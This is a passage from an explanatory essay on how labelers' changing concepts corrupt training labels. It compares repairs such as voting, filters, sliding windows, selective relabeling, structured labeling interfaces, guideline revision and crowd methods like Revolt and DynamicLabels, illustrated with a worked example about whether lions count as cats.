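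Kulesza and colleagues warned that concept evolution can harm machine learning by making labels inconsistent. In the lion case, 3% of the labels are enough to do harm. The same could happen wherever training combines a person's early and late judgments, as it does with the preference pairs for a reward model.

Errors that only become more common as a labeler tires are less dangerous, provided the items come in random order and every kind of item gets its share of the errors. If the order isn't random, tiredness can concentrate errors in the items labeled late. *Learning and Evaluation in Presence of Non-I.i.d. Label Noise* describes brain–computer interface experiments in which participants' attention changes over a long session, and warns that the resulting errors cause problems because most learning methods assume independent noise at a constant rate.

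### Corrections, votes and filters

Several standard repairs start from the assumption that errors are scattered, and some of them make the lion problem worse.

If the flip rate ρ is known, an engineer can invert the noise formula to estimate the true share as (observed share − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ). Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a version that builds this correction into the loss. Someone who checked the cat labels against the final concept would find an overall error rate of 3%. Applying that rate to the lions turns an observed share of 0.6 into (0.6 − 0.03) / 0.94, or 0.61, so the correction makes the model slightly more confident that lions are cats. The flip rate for lions is actually 0.6, but the correction requires a rate below one half, and anyone who knew the rate for lions would already have found the problem.

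Majority voting works well against slips. If three labelers each make independent errors on 10% of images, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%, or 0.9% with five labelers. But voting doesn't remove a shift that all the labelers make. Suppose three labelers see the cat pictures in the same order and all stop counting lions as cats after image 600. They label the first 30 lions Cat unanimously. If they instead change after images 300, 600 and 900, the majority still changes after image 600, and the voted labels are the same.

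Giving each labeler a different random order doesn't reliably help either. If labelers change their minds 60% of the way through, each has a 60% chance of labeling any given lion Cat. The chance of a Cat majority is then 65% with three labelers and 68% with five. Voting strengthens whichever concept supplied more labels, so it helps if labelers change their minds in the first half of the task and hurts if they change later.

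More elaborate methods weight the votes by each labeler's estimated accuracy. If the labelers' errors are independent given the true label, the best weight for a labeler with accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), as Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*. Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so these methods infer them from how often labelers agree. If labelers *i* and *j* have accuracies *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree should equal (2*a*ᵢ − 1)(2*a*ⱼ − 1). With three or more labelers, a program can solve these equations for each accuracy.

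If one labeler drops lions after image 100 and two others drop them after image 600, the early changer disagrees with the others on 25 lions, or 2.5% of the images, and the other two never disagree with each other. The equations give the early changer an accuracy of 97.5% and the other two 100%. The method therefore gives the least weight to the early changer, even though, by the final concept, that labeler mislabeled only 5 images and the others mislabeled 30 each.

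Filters delete labels that look wrong. A common kind trains a model on part of the data, then flags labels in the rest that differ from the model's predictions. Here the model predicts Cat for lions, so the filter flags the 20 lions labeled Not Cat. Deleting them leaves 30 lions, all labeled Cat. The training data are now consistent, but a model trained on them learns the old concept. If the engineer also runs the filter on the test set, the 2-point loss disappears, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 100%.

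Sending the flagged items back to the labeler is less drastic but may achieve nothing. The labeler looks at 20 lions labeled Not Cat and confirms every label, because lions are not cats. The 30 labels that need changing are never flagged, because they match the model's predictions. The review would help only if the labeler wondered why so many lions had been flagged and looked for the rest.

### Keeping only recent labels

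A sliding window, which trains the model only on the most recent labels, corrects how it classifies lions. The last 400 images contain 20 lions, all labeled Not Cat. But the window discards 570 good labels along with the 30 bad ones. If the full job included ten hairless cats spread evenly, only four would remain. The window must also be shorter than 800 images. At 800 it contains 20 lions with each label, and beyond that most of its lions are labeled Cat, so the model learns the old concept again. The engineer therefore needs some idea of when the labeler's concept changed.

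The theory behind windows addresses a different problem. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives the example of face recognition, where faces change as people age. In the paper's model, items arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution. The learner predicts each item's label before seeing it, and the prediction is correct if it matches the target function at that moment. Between one item and the next, the target function may change its labels for at most a fraction Δ of items.

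A learner that fits the last *m* labels has two sources of error. The older labels reflect earlier targets, which adds about Δ*m*/2 when the target drifts at a steady rate Δ. Having few labels adds roughly *d*·log(*m*/*d*)/*m*, where *d* measures the flexibility of the candidate rules as the size of the largest set of items they can label in every possible way. Increasing *m* raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best *m*, the error is at most on the order of √(*d*Δ log(1/Δ)), so quadrupling the drift rate roughly doubles the bound.

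The same bound covers a single sudden change, as in the lion case. A window of all 1,000 images has a drift term of 0.03, because 60% of its labels predate a change that affects 5% of images. With *d* set to 10 and constant factors ignored, the second term is 0.046, for a total of 0.076. A window of the last 400 images has no drift term, but its second term is 0.092. By this rough calculation, a learner that followed the bound would use the whole history and keep labeling lions as cats. That is sensible if the aim is a low total error and old labels can only be kept or dropped.

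Hanneke and colleagues also describe a learner that doesn't need information about the drift in advance. It extends its window backward as long as a single rule fits the labels with few enough mistakes. With the constants in their proof, 30 lion images with contradictory labels would not stop it from using all 1,000 images.

Mazzetto and colleagues apply a similar idea to labelers whose accuracy changes, for instance because they get tired. Their program estimates each labeler's current accuracy over windows of several lengths and compares the estimates to choose how far back to look. In their tests, it adapted to changing accuracy better than fixed-length windows. This is a reasonable way to handle fatigue, since a labeler's accuracy this morning may be a poor guide to their accuracy now. It would not help with the three labelers who drop lions together, because their rate of agreement never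 changes.

In the drifting-target model, an old label was correct when it was given and nobody changes it later, though it may be a poor guide to the current target. Even when Hanneke and colleagues let the learner choose which labels to request, it can request only the label of the item that has just arrived. But when a labeler decides that lions are not cats, the decision also applies to the lions they have already labeled. The labeler can look at those pictures again and correct their labels, as well as keep or drop them.

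### Relabeling only what changed

Correcting old labels takes little work if somebody can find the ones that need to change. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* describes a way to find them when the concept is a written rule that a program can run. For example, the old rule for Cat might be "belongs to the cat family and is a real animal", the new rule might add "and is kept as a pet", and each picture might come with a record of the species and setting.

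The program first breaks both rules into conditions joined by *and*, *or* and *not*, then lists the differences. Here the only difference is one added condition. Other possible differences are a removed condition, an *and* that became an *or*, or a new threshold. In the paper's threshold example, a bank that treated payments above 5,000 as suspicious lowers the limit to 3,000, which can affect only payments between the two amounts.

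Next, the program looks for old labels that the change cannot affect. It keeps a record, called provenance, of the conditions that produced each label. When conditions are joined by *and*, failing one unchanged condition settles the label. A dog fails the condition "belongs to the cat family", so it stays in Not Cat whatever the new condition is. A cartoon cat stays there too, because it isn't a real animal. When conditions are joined by *or*, meeting one unchanged condition settles the label. The program certifies these labels as stable. Any label it cannot certify becomes a candidate for relabeling, even if it later turns out to be right.

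The candidates in the cat job are the real members of the cat family. If the record shows whether a candidate meets the new condition, the program applies the new rule and changes the label if necessary, so lions in the wild move to Not Cat and tabbies on sofas keep their label. A person has to judge other candidates, such as a tiger in a private garden or a picture with no recorded setting. Because people have limited time, the program sends them only some of these, favoring uncertain cases and avoiding near-duplicates.

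Finally, the program updates the existing model instead of training a new one. It trains the model on the changed labels and a small sample of the certified ones, which reduces the risk that the model gets worse on examples it already classified correctly. It also stores each version of the rule and the model in case labelers return to an earlier definition.

The paper tests the method on synthetic mobile payments, census records, network traffic and a citation graph of research papers, with rule changes made for the purpose. These are averages over the four datasets and five kinds of rule change:

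| Method | Accuracy under the new rule | Affected records found | Old records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Train on the most recent 20% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 389 s |
| Recheck a random selection | 88.8% | 71.1% | 14.7% | 210 s |
| Recheck where the model is least certain | 90.1% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 226 s |
| Relabel selectively and update | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
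| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

Selective relabeling comes within half a point of relabeling everything, takes less than a fifth of the time, and beats the sliding window by 3.8 points. However, a uniformly random 14.7% of the records should include about 14.7% of the affected ones, and the table lists 71.1%. Either that column measures something other than simple coverage or it contains an error. In a separate test, in which an old definition returns, relabeling everything and retraining gives 91.4% accuracy the first time and only 84.8% when the same definition comes back, although the rule is identical. The logic of the certificates doesn't depend on these figures, but the size of the advantage is uncertain until someone repeats the experiments.

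The 94.6% result falls short of 100% even though the paper proves that the method misses no affected records. The proof assumes complete provenance, meaning a full record of the conditions behind each label. According to the paper, a practical system may compress or approximate the provenance, and can then miss affected records. In a stress test with only 40% of the provenance available, a system that guessed at the missing parts found about 83% of the affected records.

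The results in the table required no human labeling because the program could apply every revised rule itself. In a separate test, some revised labels needed a human answer. With 32 such answers, the method scored 89.2 on macro-F1, a measure that gives every class equal weight, compared with 85.8 when the program chose uncertain items from the whole collection and 83.5 when it chose at random. The method saves less time when a rule change affects more records. The update was more than eight times as fast as full relabeling when the change affected 5% of the records, but in several tests it was less than twice as fast when the change affected 70%.

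The labeler in the cat job can't use this method without a written rule, but a much simpler record would be enough. If the labeler had written "lion" beside each lion when labeling it, one search would find all 30 old labels, and changing them would recover the full 5 points without discarding any images. Changing only six would leave 24 lions labeled Cat and 26 labeled Not Cat, barely enough to tip the model toward the new rule.

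## Structured labeling: the interface and its tests

Structured labeling gives the labeler a place on the screen for notes such as "lion". The labeler still answers Yes or No for each item, but also groups it with similar items under that answer and names the group. The labeler can later move the whole group to the other answer.

### Groups inside each answer

Kulesza and colleagues kept the familiar bins and let labelers create groups inside them. According to the University of Cambridge notes, the top-level choices are "yes", "no" and "could be". Under each one, the labeler drags an item onto an existing group or starts a new one, and types a short tag describing what the group holds. Labelers can make as many groups as they like, or none, in which case they have an ordinary labeling screen with a third bin.

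In Amershi's slides, the cat screen begins with two groups, "Definitely Cat" and "Definitely Not Cat", and gains others, such as "Cat Poster" and "Lions", as odd pictures turn up. If the cat job used such a screen, the labeler would still put the lion at picture 20 under Cat, but in a new group tagged "Lions". At picture 45, the labeler would put the cartoon in a new group tagged "Cartoons" under Not Cat. When the tiger appeared at picture 110 and the labeler decided that the job was about pets, the Lions group would be visible under Cat, which was now the wrong answer. The labeler would drag the group to Not Cat, add the tiger and change the tag to "Big cats". When the second cartoon appeared at picture 200, the labeler would see the Cartoons group and add the picture to it. The finished dataset would label big cats and cartoons consistently.

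The tag prevented the contradiction over cartoons because the labeler could read the old decision instead of remembering it. Moving the group prevented the contradiction over big cats because one drag changed every label in the group. Course slides from the University of Washington likewise describe grouping and tagging as ways to make decisions visible, and moving, merging and splitting groups as ways to help people revise them. Splitting helps when a decision turns out to cover two kinds of item. If the Big cats group contains a tiger kept in a garden, the labeler can separate it from the wild ones and move it back to Cat. Merging helps when a labeler has made separate groups for lions and tigers and later sees no reason to treat them differently.

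The "could be" bin holds items that the labeler isn't ready to decide. With only two bins, a labeler who sees a lion in picture 20 has to decide whether big cats belong in the category after seeing just 19 other pictures. With a third bin, the labeler can set lions aside until it is clear what kind of lions the data contains and how many. According to the Cambridge notes, vague boundaries between labels can undermine a labeler's confidence throughout the job, and a place for undecided items should ease this. Someone still has to sort the items in the bin before training or exclude them. If all the lions are excluded, the model has no labeled examples of them and will probably classify them by their resemblance to house cats.

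The groups can be useful even when they are incomplete. In the larger job, 30 lions arrive before the labeler changes the rule and 20 arrive afterward. Suppose the first 10 went into Definitely Cat before the labeler thought of making a group for lions. Moving the Lions group to Not Cat then changes 20 labels, which leaves 10 lions labeled Cat and 40 labeled Not Cat. A model that follows the majority now learns that lions are not cats.

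A tag such as "Lions" records which pictures a decision covered but not why the labeler made it. Tigers should get the same label if the reason was that lions belong to the cat family, but not if it was that this particular lion lived in someone's house. A labeler who returns after a month and reads only "Lions" has to work out the reason again. Groups also force the labeler to choose one place for an item that is odd in two ways, such as a cartoon lion. If it goes under Cartoons, it won't move with the other big cats.

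### Suggestions from the program

Kulesza and colleagues also built an assisted version, which writes a short summary of each group's contents below the labeler's own tag. When a new item appears, the program uses an animation and a yellow star to point out the group it recommends. It also shows thumbnails of similar items from the rest of the dataset beside the current one, so that the labeler can judge whether a new group is worth making. For example, a rule about lions deserves more thought if 50 more lions are coming than if this is the only one.

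A patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how the program can summarize a group and make a recommendation for a new item. The program builds the summary from search terms associated with the items in the group. To make the recommendation, it measures how similar the new item is to each group or to individual items in the groups. The claims cover a program that measures similarity using any one of TF-IDF, cosine similarity or shortest link.

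TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs on a page and the fewer other pages contain it. A common version multiplies the word's count on the page by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose a labeler is sorting 200 web pages for a gardening classifier. "Garden" occurs on 160 of them, "compost" on 20 and "admission" on 10, so the multipliers are 0.22, 2.30 and 3.00. A new page arrives, and the labeler already has two groups with one page in each:

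| Page | "garden" | "admission" | "compost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Page in the group "Botanical gardens" | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Page in the group "Growing vegetables" | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Cosine similarity treats each row as a list of numbers. It multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for pages that use the words in the same proportions and 0 for pages with no words in common. With the raw counts, the new page scores 0.97 against the botanical page and 0.89 against the vegetable page, because all three pages use "garden" a lot. With the TF-IDF weights, the scores are 0.93 and 0.38, which gives the program a much stronger reason to recommend Botanical gardens.

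Shortest link extends such a measure from pages to groups by using the distance from the new item to the group's closest member. This suits groups with varied members, since an item needs to match only one of them. But it can also lead a labeler to widen a group gradually without meaning to, by accepting a series of suggestions that each look reasonable. For example, a page about a botanical garden's café may join Botanical gardens, followed by a page about cafés in parks because it is similar to the first page, and then a page about city restaurants because it is similar to the second.

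The recommendations also follow the labeler's old decisions. If the labeler has come to think that lions are not cats but hasn't moved the Lions group, the program will still suggest putting the next lion there, under Cat. This is less harmful than a filter that deletes the newer labels, because the suggestion draws the labeler's attention to the old group when it needs moving, though a labeler in a hurry may just accept it.

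### What the experiments measured

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study, and concluded that people label more consistently with structured labeling than with traditional bins. According to Amershi's slides, people also revised their labels significantly more often and preferred the new interface. They used the groups when the interface offered them, which is some evidence that they found grouping worth the extra work, since it was optional.

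The slides list label consistency, the mean number of groups and the number of revisions, along with three chi-square statistics: 6.53, 12 and 20.19. They don't show which statistic belongs to which measure. Each has two degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a value of *x* or more with probability e^(−*x*/2), which gives about 0.038, 0.0025 and 0.00004. All three are below the usual 5% threshold, so the difference in label consistency is statistically significant whichever statistic belongs to it.

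Two degrees of freedom fit a comparison of three interfaces, here the traditional, structured and assisted ones. Such a test shows that the three are unlikely to be all alike, but not which of them differ. The result could be just as significant if the groups produced all of the benefit and the program's suggestions produced none. Showing that the suggestions help would require comparing the assisted interface directly with the structured one. Even that comparison would not separate the effect of the star from those of the summaries and thumbnails, because the assisted interface has all three.

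More revisions might mean that labelers were bringing old labels into line with a new rule, or that they kept changing their minds because changing was easy. The gain in consistency favors the first explanation. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of a different interface, also favors it. People in that study could examine several possible models while training a system, and they took to revision naturally. Labelers may have wanted to revise all along and lacked an easy way to do it.

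The consistency score was probably a form of the adjusted Rand index, because the 2014 paper cites Hubert and Arabie's 1985 article on comparing partitions and a later article on using the index to evaluate classifiers. The index compares two ways of dividing the same items. It counts the pairs of items that are grouped together in both divisions, subtracts the number expected by chance, and rescales the result so that identical divisions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If a labeler sorts five lions and five cartoons by putting every lion in Cat and every cartoon in Not Cat, the score is 1. If two of the cartoons go in Cat instead, it drops to 0.29. Putting every lion in Not Cat and every cartoon in Cat also scores 1, because the index doesn't depend on the names of the bins.

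### Consistent labels and correct ones

A labeler who puts every picture in Not Cat is self-consistent, so a measure of self-consistency would not detect the mislabeled cats. How much this matters depends on whose concept the labels are meant to capture. When an engineer labels mail for her own filter, the correct labels are those that fit her final idea of the category. If she moves her groups as that idea changes, making the labels consistent also makes them correct. A hired labeler is supposed to apply someone else's concept, and may misunderstand that concept but still sort everything into neat groups. The groups would still help the person who ordered the labels, who could find the mistake by reading ten tags instead of checking a thousand labels.

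*Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations* (Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang, 2023) directly measured correctness in other interfaces, using labels that form a hierarchy, with narrow categories inside broad ones. Labeling schemes that used the hierarchy outperformed those that ignored it and reached a mean F1 of 0.70. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that workers assigned, and a perfect score is 1. This result supports the idea that a visible structure helps people choose correctly. However, labelers with a fixed hierarchy do not have to invent categories, which is the part of structured labeling where concepts change.

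Desmond and colleagues (2021) had 54 crowdworkers label examples using 21 possible labels, and gave some of them an assistant that suggested the most probable labels for each example. The assisted workers labeled more accurately. That task had right answers, which a good suggestion could help a labeler reach. In structured labeling, a suggestion can only bring labelers closer to their own earlier groups, so its value depends on how good those groups are.

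The 2014 paper's abstract and Amershi's summary claim more consistent labels, but neither claims that a model trained on those labels performed better. The gain for a model would depend on which contradictions the interface removed. In the job with 50 lions, correcting the 30 outdated lion labels raises the model's true accuracy by 5 points. Correcting 30 slips scattered over a thousand pictures would improve the labeler's consistency about as much as correcting the lion labels, but would barely affect the model's accuracy. A test of structured labeling should therefore train a model on each set of labels and score it on test labels updated to match the labeler's final concept.

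The groups can also help a developer after training. Amershi notes that they contain information that plain labels lack, including possible features for the model and a way to break down its accuracy by group. A model can be 95% accurate overall and still fail on every lion. If the test pictures are tagged, a table of accuracy by group will show 0% for lions. One version of the patented method also trains the learning algorithm on the groups, so the model could learn to recognize lions separately. If the labeler then moved the lion group, the developer could change the answer the model gives for lions.

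### The price in time

Making groups and typing tags takes effort. The patent describes a database that logs how long people spend on tags and on placing items, so the designers considered this. But Amershi's list of findings doesn't include labeling time.

*FARPLS* (2024), a later paper, gives some idea of how much time a more elaborate interface might add. It describes an interface for people stating their preferences between robot movements, which groups the movements by their features, displays extra information about them, and suggests a break when the labeler becomes inconsistent. Labelers who used it had an average consistency score of 0.89, against 0.79 for those with a basic interface. The standard deviations were 0.16 and 0.15, so the gap is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The average labeling time rose 39%, from 1,350 to 1,877 seconds. Labelers with the fuller interface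 sped up more as they worked, so the slowdown might be smaller in a longer job.

A fair comparison would give labelers on the basic interface the same amount of time as those using structured labeling. With 39% more time, they could recheck roughly two in five of their choices, which might also make them more consistent. If one group has both a better interface and more time, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

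The extra time structured labeling takes is worthwhile only if the concept changes. Suppose filing each picture in a group takes one second longer than clicking a bin, which adds 1,000 seconds to a job with 1,000 pictures. If the labeler decides after picture 600 that lions no longer belong in the category, finding the old lion labels on the two-bin screen means looking back through 600 pictures, which takes 600 seconds at one second each. With groups, the labeler can move all the lions in a single drag. On these made-up figures, grouping saves time overall only after the rule has changed twice. This assumes that people with two bins go back to check their old labels. Many probably don't, in which case grouping leads to corrections that would otherwise never happen. For a job like sorting handwritten digits, where few people change their minds, plain bins are quicker and probably just as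 good.

### Sorting patients' videos

Labelers can also become more consistent by comparing items instead of assigning categories directly. In the Assess MS project, neurologists compared patients' videos with one another, and the researchers worked out the grades from those comparisons. The Cambridge notes, whose writers describe the redesign as their own work, explain that people are better at relative judgments than at placing a single video on a scale.

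The interface, SorTable, showed sets of videos on a touch screen. The neurologist dragged them into order of severity, and the program displayed the selected video's left and right neighbors. A two-finger gesture brought up any two videos for direct comparison. The neurologist could stack videos that looked equally severe. Sorting a set gives much more information than judging one pair, because putting eight videos in order settles all 28 pairs among them. Stacks reduce the work further, since a neurologist who has made three stacks only has to order those three. Working in sets also lets the neurologist keep several patients in short-term memory while placing the next one.

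According to the notes, the new labels improved the algorithm's accuracy by 10%. The structured labeling findings include no such result for a trained model. However, patients have a natural order, from less to more impaired, whereas it makes little sense to ask whether a lion is more of a cat than a cartoon is.

Sorting should cope well with concept evolution that only shifts the boundary between grades. If a neurologist decides that grade 2 should begin at a milder level of impairment, the order of the videos stays the same and only the line between grades 1 and 2 has to move. Every affected label changes at once, much as it does when a labeler drags a group. If the neurologist instead starts to give tremor more weight than slowness, the order is out of date, and moving the line won't fix it.

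### Rules in place of groups

Dragging groups works for hundreds of items but not for tens of thousands. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018), by Felix, Dasgupta and Bertini, also objects that structured labeling has limited transparency, because the labeler teaches the system only through examples and it isn't always clear what the model has learned from them. In their alternative, the analyst describes each label with a list of terms, and the program finds matching documents. Analysts who change their minds about a label can edit its list.

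To score a document, the program multiplies each listed term's frequency in the document by the square of a weight for how rare the term is in the collection. It adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the number of listed terms in the document. By default, any score above zero counts as a match, so a single listed term is enough. Analysts can raise the threshold or write stricter rules with *and*, *or* and *not*. The program also suggests new labels and terms, and shows which documents match more than one label.

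The researchers tried it with Agari, a security company that had more than 60,000 emails from a network of scammers. The company had already identified three types of scam and listed six to twelve keywords for each. Some keywords were too broad. "Wonderful" was meant to find romance scams, but it also matched rental scams in which people called a house wonderful. The analysts removed such words and added exclusions, such as "rental application" for the romance label. Then they hid the labeled documents and looked for new types of scam among the rest.

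They finished with 12 types. One new type matched only 0.32% of the relevant documents, but the investigators considered it important because it was a new and well-defined scam. A small random sample of the emails could easily have missed it. The researchers read up to about 100 matching conversations for each type and found that, on average, 94% of the matches were correct. The rental and romance types had the lowest rates, at 77% and 79%. These figures don't measure how many scams of each type the rules missed.

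In a separate study, nine people with data analysis experience had an hour to devise labels for 19,348 reviews of nine types of business. On average, they found 81% of the types, though some found far fewer because they spent the hour perfecting their first labels. They rated the tool's usability at 85 out of 100. Before starting, they had guessed which labels they would find, and six of the nine said afterwards that their final set was different or very different from the guess. So most of them changed their ideas about the categories, as one would expect if reading the reviews shapes those ideas.

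The terms people chose were only slightly easier to interpret than those from topic modeling, an automatic method that groups words that tend to occur together. When outside raters matched each list of terms to a type of business, their agreement was 0.74 for the people's lists and 0.72 for the topic modeling lists. No one in the study used structured labeling, so the results can't show whether editing rules works better than moving groups.

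The researchers also gave three participants the correct categories and had them write the best rules they could. A classifier trained on the documents that matched those rules found many more of the relevant documents than the rules alone did, with similar precision. The paper's discussion calls the classifier's performance comparable to that of a model trained on the true labels, but in the experiment the model trained on the true labels outperformed all the others. Because the participants already knew the categories, the test left out the stage at which people discover and revise them.

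Unlike groups, written rules give a program a text to compare before and after a revision. Selective relabeling, which rechecks only the labels that a new definition could affect, needs such a text. But someone has to put the concept into words that appear in the documents. That was easy for "mystery shopper" scams, which nearly always contain those words, and hard for romance scams, which involve long conversations in ordinary language. For pictures of lions, a list of words would be useless without captions, and dragging a group would be simpler.

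An analyst working alone can also fail to notice that a category is missing. Park and colleagues (2024) built DynamicLabels, which lets a machine learning practitioner draft a set of labels and send it to crowdworkers. The workers label examples with the draft and suggest new labels, and the practitioner uses both to revise the set. In a study with 16 participants and two datasets, the feedback helped practitioners see other points of view and find weaknesses in their drafts. For example, if a draft has only Cat and Not Cat, a worker might suggest "big cat" before anyone has labeled a thousand pictures, prompting the practitioner to decide how to label lions.

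## Written guidelines and how they change

A labeler who works alone can record a rule, such as how to label lions, in the name of a group. When other people have to apply the rule, someone must write it down clearly enough that they all interpret it the same way. The first draft rarely achieves this, so the guideline's owner revises it as they learn where people's interpretations differ.

### Drafting from disagreements

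Experts who label data for their own use often write the guideline and the first labels together. Two or more of them label the same small sample separately. They compare labels, discuss every item they disagree on, and rewrite the guideline to settle those items. Then they repeat the process with a fresh sample, because agreement on the old items may only show that everyone remembers the discussion. Once disagreements become rare, they divide up the rest of the data and label it.

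Suppose two people start with the guideline "Choose Cat if the picture shows a cat" and label the same 50 pictures. They disagree about a lion, so they add a sentence about big cats. The next 50 pictures include a bronze statue of a cat, so they add a sentence about statues. If a kind of item makes up 1% of the data, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.99⁵⁰). After four rounds, or 200 pictures, the chance is still 13%. If a project has a few dozen kinds of odd item, each this rare, labelers will almost certainly see some of them for the first time after these rounds, during the main labeling.

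Park and colleagues heard much the same when they interviewed eight machine learning practitioners before building DynamicLabels. The practitioners drafted labels from a small sample, tried them on a larger one, and repeated this until they found no major problems. One said that outside labelers always asked unexpected questions, even after several rounds within the team. Another said that teams answered such questions by adding rules, which later slowed and confused the labelers. The same practitioner found it fairly easy to spot edge cases that needed an extra description, but very hard to spot ones that needed a different set of categories. Guidelines therefore tend to grow by additions, even where a reorganization would be better.

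Agreement between the people who wrote a guideline also overstates how well the text works, because they may be applying decisions they discussed but never wrote down. A better test is to have someone who took no part in those discussions label data using the text.

### The rules for search results

Google has published one of the longest-running examples of a guideline under revision. More than 10,000 people, whom it calls search quality raters, judge its search results. They rate how well a page achieves its purpose, from Lowest to Highest, and how well a result serves the person searching, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) tell them to set aside their own opinions and preferences and follow 182 pages of instructions and examples.

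Some of that length comes from exceptions. For example, Google's rule for marking pages with the same content as duplicates depends on whether the search is broad or specific. If someone searches for how to choose a motorcycle battery and two sites carry the same article, the results are duplicates because a reader gains nothing from the second. The rule is different for a search for the lyrics of "Material Girl", because people may want to compare different sites' versions. Labelers get worked examples of both kinds of search.

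The document has not grown steadily, however. The page counts below come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015), the site's reports on the October 2020, July 2022, November 2023 and January 2025 revisions, and the latest version of the guidelines.

| Version | Pages |
|---|---|
| 2011 (leaked copy) | 125 |
| November 2015 | 160 |
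| December 2019 | 168 |
| October 2020 | 175 |
| October 2021 | 172 |
| July 2022 | 167 |
| December 2022 | 176 |
| November 2023 | 168 |
| March 2024 | 170 |
| January 2025 | 181 |
| September 2025 | 182 |

More than half of the growth since 2011 came before the end of 2015, and Google has shortened the document at least three times since. In November 2023 it simplified one of the scales and removed outdated and redundant examples. Most of the rewriting doesn't show up in page counts. The October 2020 revision added only seven pages, but Search Engine Roundtable compared the text and found 281 replacements and 233 insertions.

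Google gives several reasons for revising its guideline. Some revisions address problems in search results, such as the examples of hoaxes and misleading pages added in 2017. Others address difficulties among the labelers. In 2020, for instance, Google explained how to tell whether a dictionary or encyclopedia page would be useful for a given search. Other revisions tidy the wording. Google (2015) said it rewrote the guideline because what users wanted had changed now that people carried phones. This is concept drift, so a more careful first draft would not have prevented the revision.

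Whether an old label is still correct depends on why the guidelines changed. If the change only clarified a rule, the label is still correct as long as the labeler had guessed the intended rule. A label from before smartphones may have been right at the time but wrong for today's users. A change of policy can make even a careful label on an unchanged page wrong.

### One dataset, several rulebooks

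Unless someone redoes the old labels, revising a guideline leaves a dataset with labels made under different versions. After several revisions, the share of labels that are outdated can exceed the share of items that any one revision affects. If revision *k* affects a fraction *a*ₖ of the items and arrives when a fraction *f*ₖ of the labels are finished, the outdated share is the sum of *a*ₖ*f*ₖ over all revisions, assuming that items arrive in random order and each revision affects different items. For example, five evenly spaced revisions that each affect 2% of the items would leave 2% × (1/6 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 4/6 + 5/6), or 5%, of the labels outdated. Only the last sixth of the labels would have been made under the current guideline. Keeping just those would discard 83% of the data to remove the outdated 5%, so selective relabeling is again the better repair.

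Google's log lists four revisions between September 2023 and September 2025, so ratings collected evenly over those two years would fall under five versions. How much this matters depends on how the ratings are used. In a side-by-side test, a labeler compares results from the current search engine with results from a proposed change, and judges both under the same version. A later revision might change which side wins, but the labeler would still judge both sides by the same standard. If the average rating rose between 2023 and 2025, however, the cause could be better results or a more generous definition. Google also uses the ratings as examples of helpful and unhelpful results to improve its systems, and a mixture of versions could matter there in the same way as a mixture of labels for lions.

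### Setting the boundary afterward

Chang and colleagues argue that writing a complete guideline is often prohibitively hard, even for concepts that look simple. In their 2017 system, *Revolt*, crowdworkers find the unclear cases, and the requester (the person who ordered the labels) decides those cases at the end.

The work has three stages. In the vote stage, several workers label the same items without a detailed guideline. Items they agree on keep that label. In the explain stage, workers give reasons for their labels on the disputed items. One might write that a lion belongs to the cat family, and another that nobody keeps lions as pets. In the categorize stage, workers use these explanations to sort the disputed items into related groups, such as lions or cartoon cats. The requester receives the agreed labels and the groups, and can decide whether each whole group belongs in the category.

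This method spreads structured labeling across a crowd. In structured labeling, the person who makes the groups also decides where they belong, but here the requester decides. Workers only have to describe what makes an item unclear, so they don't need to guess what the requester wants. A requester who later changes the boundary can move the groups again without collecting new data.

Chang and colleagues compared Revolt with conventional crowdsourced labeling and found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without a guideline, but cost more. Revolt was also more accurate and cost less than a version in which workers did not collaborate.

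Whether Revolt's extra work is worthwhile depends on how often the requester's concept changes. Suppose three workers vote on each of 1,000 pictures, which takes 3,000 clicks, and they disagree on 100 of them. Each worker then explains and categorizes all 100. If an explanation takes as much effort as five clicks and a categorization as much as three, this adds the equivalent of 2,400 clicks, for a total of 5,400, or 1.8 times the effort of voting alone. Ordinary labeling under a written guideline would take 3,000 clicks, plus another 3,000 each time the requester rewrote the guideline and started over. With these invented figures, Revolt takes less effort if the concept changes even once. It loses that advantage if the requester can identify the affected pictures and relabel only those.

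The vote stage finds only the cases on which workers happen to disagree, so it can miss some that the requester would decide differently. If a share *q* of workers count lions as cats, three randomly chosen workers agree about a lion with probability *q*³ + (1 − *q*)³. For *q* = 0.8 this is 52%, so of 50 lions, about 26 would get a unanimous vote, nearly always for Cat, and about 24 would reach the later stages. The requester would see a group called "lions" and might move it to Not Cat without knowing that other lions had already been labeled Cat. Searching the agreed cats for lions would fix this. If every worker counted lions as cats, no such group would form, and a requester who disagreed would get no warning.

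Revolt should handle one worker's concept evolution better. If a worker stops including lions in the category halfway through, they will start to disagree with the others about lions, and Revolt will send those pictures to the explain stage.

### Asking the crowd for categories

Revolt's experiments dealt with Yes-or-No categories, while DynamicLabels handles sets of several labels. In DynamicLabels, each crowdworker first invents labels for 30 images, and only then labels the same images with the practitioner's draft labels. This order is meant to get independent opinions, since seeing the draft first would probably have influenced the workers' own ideas. Workers can mark an image "others" if no label fits, but they must say why.

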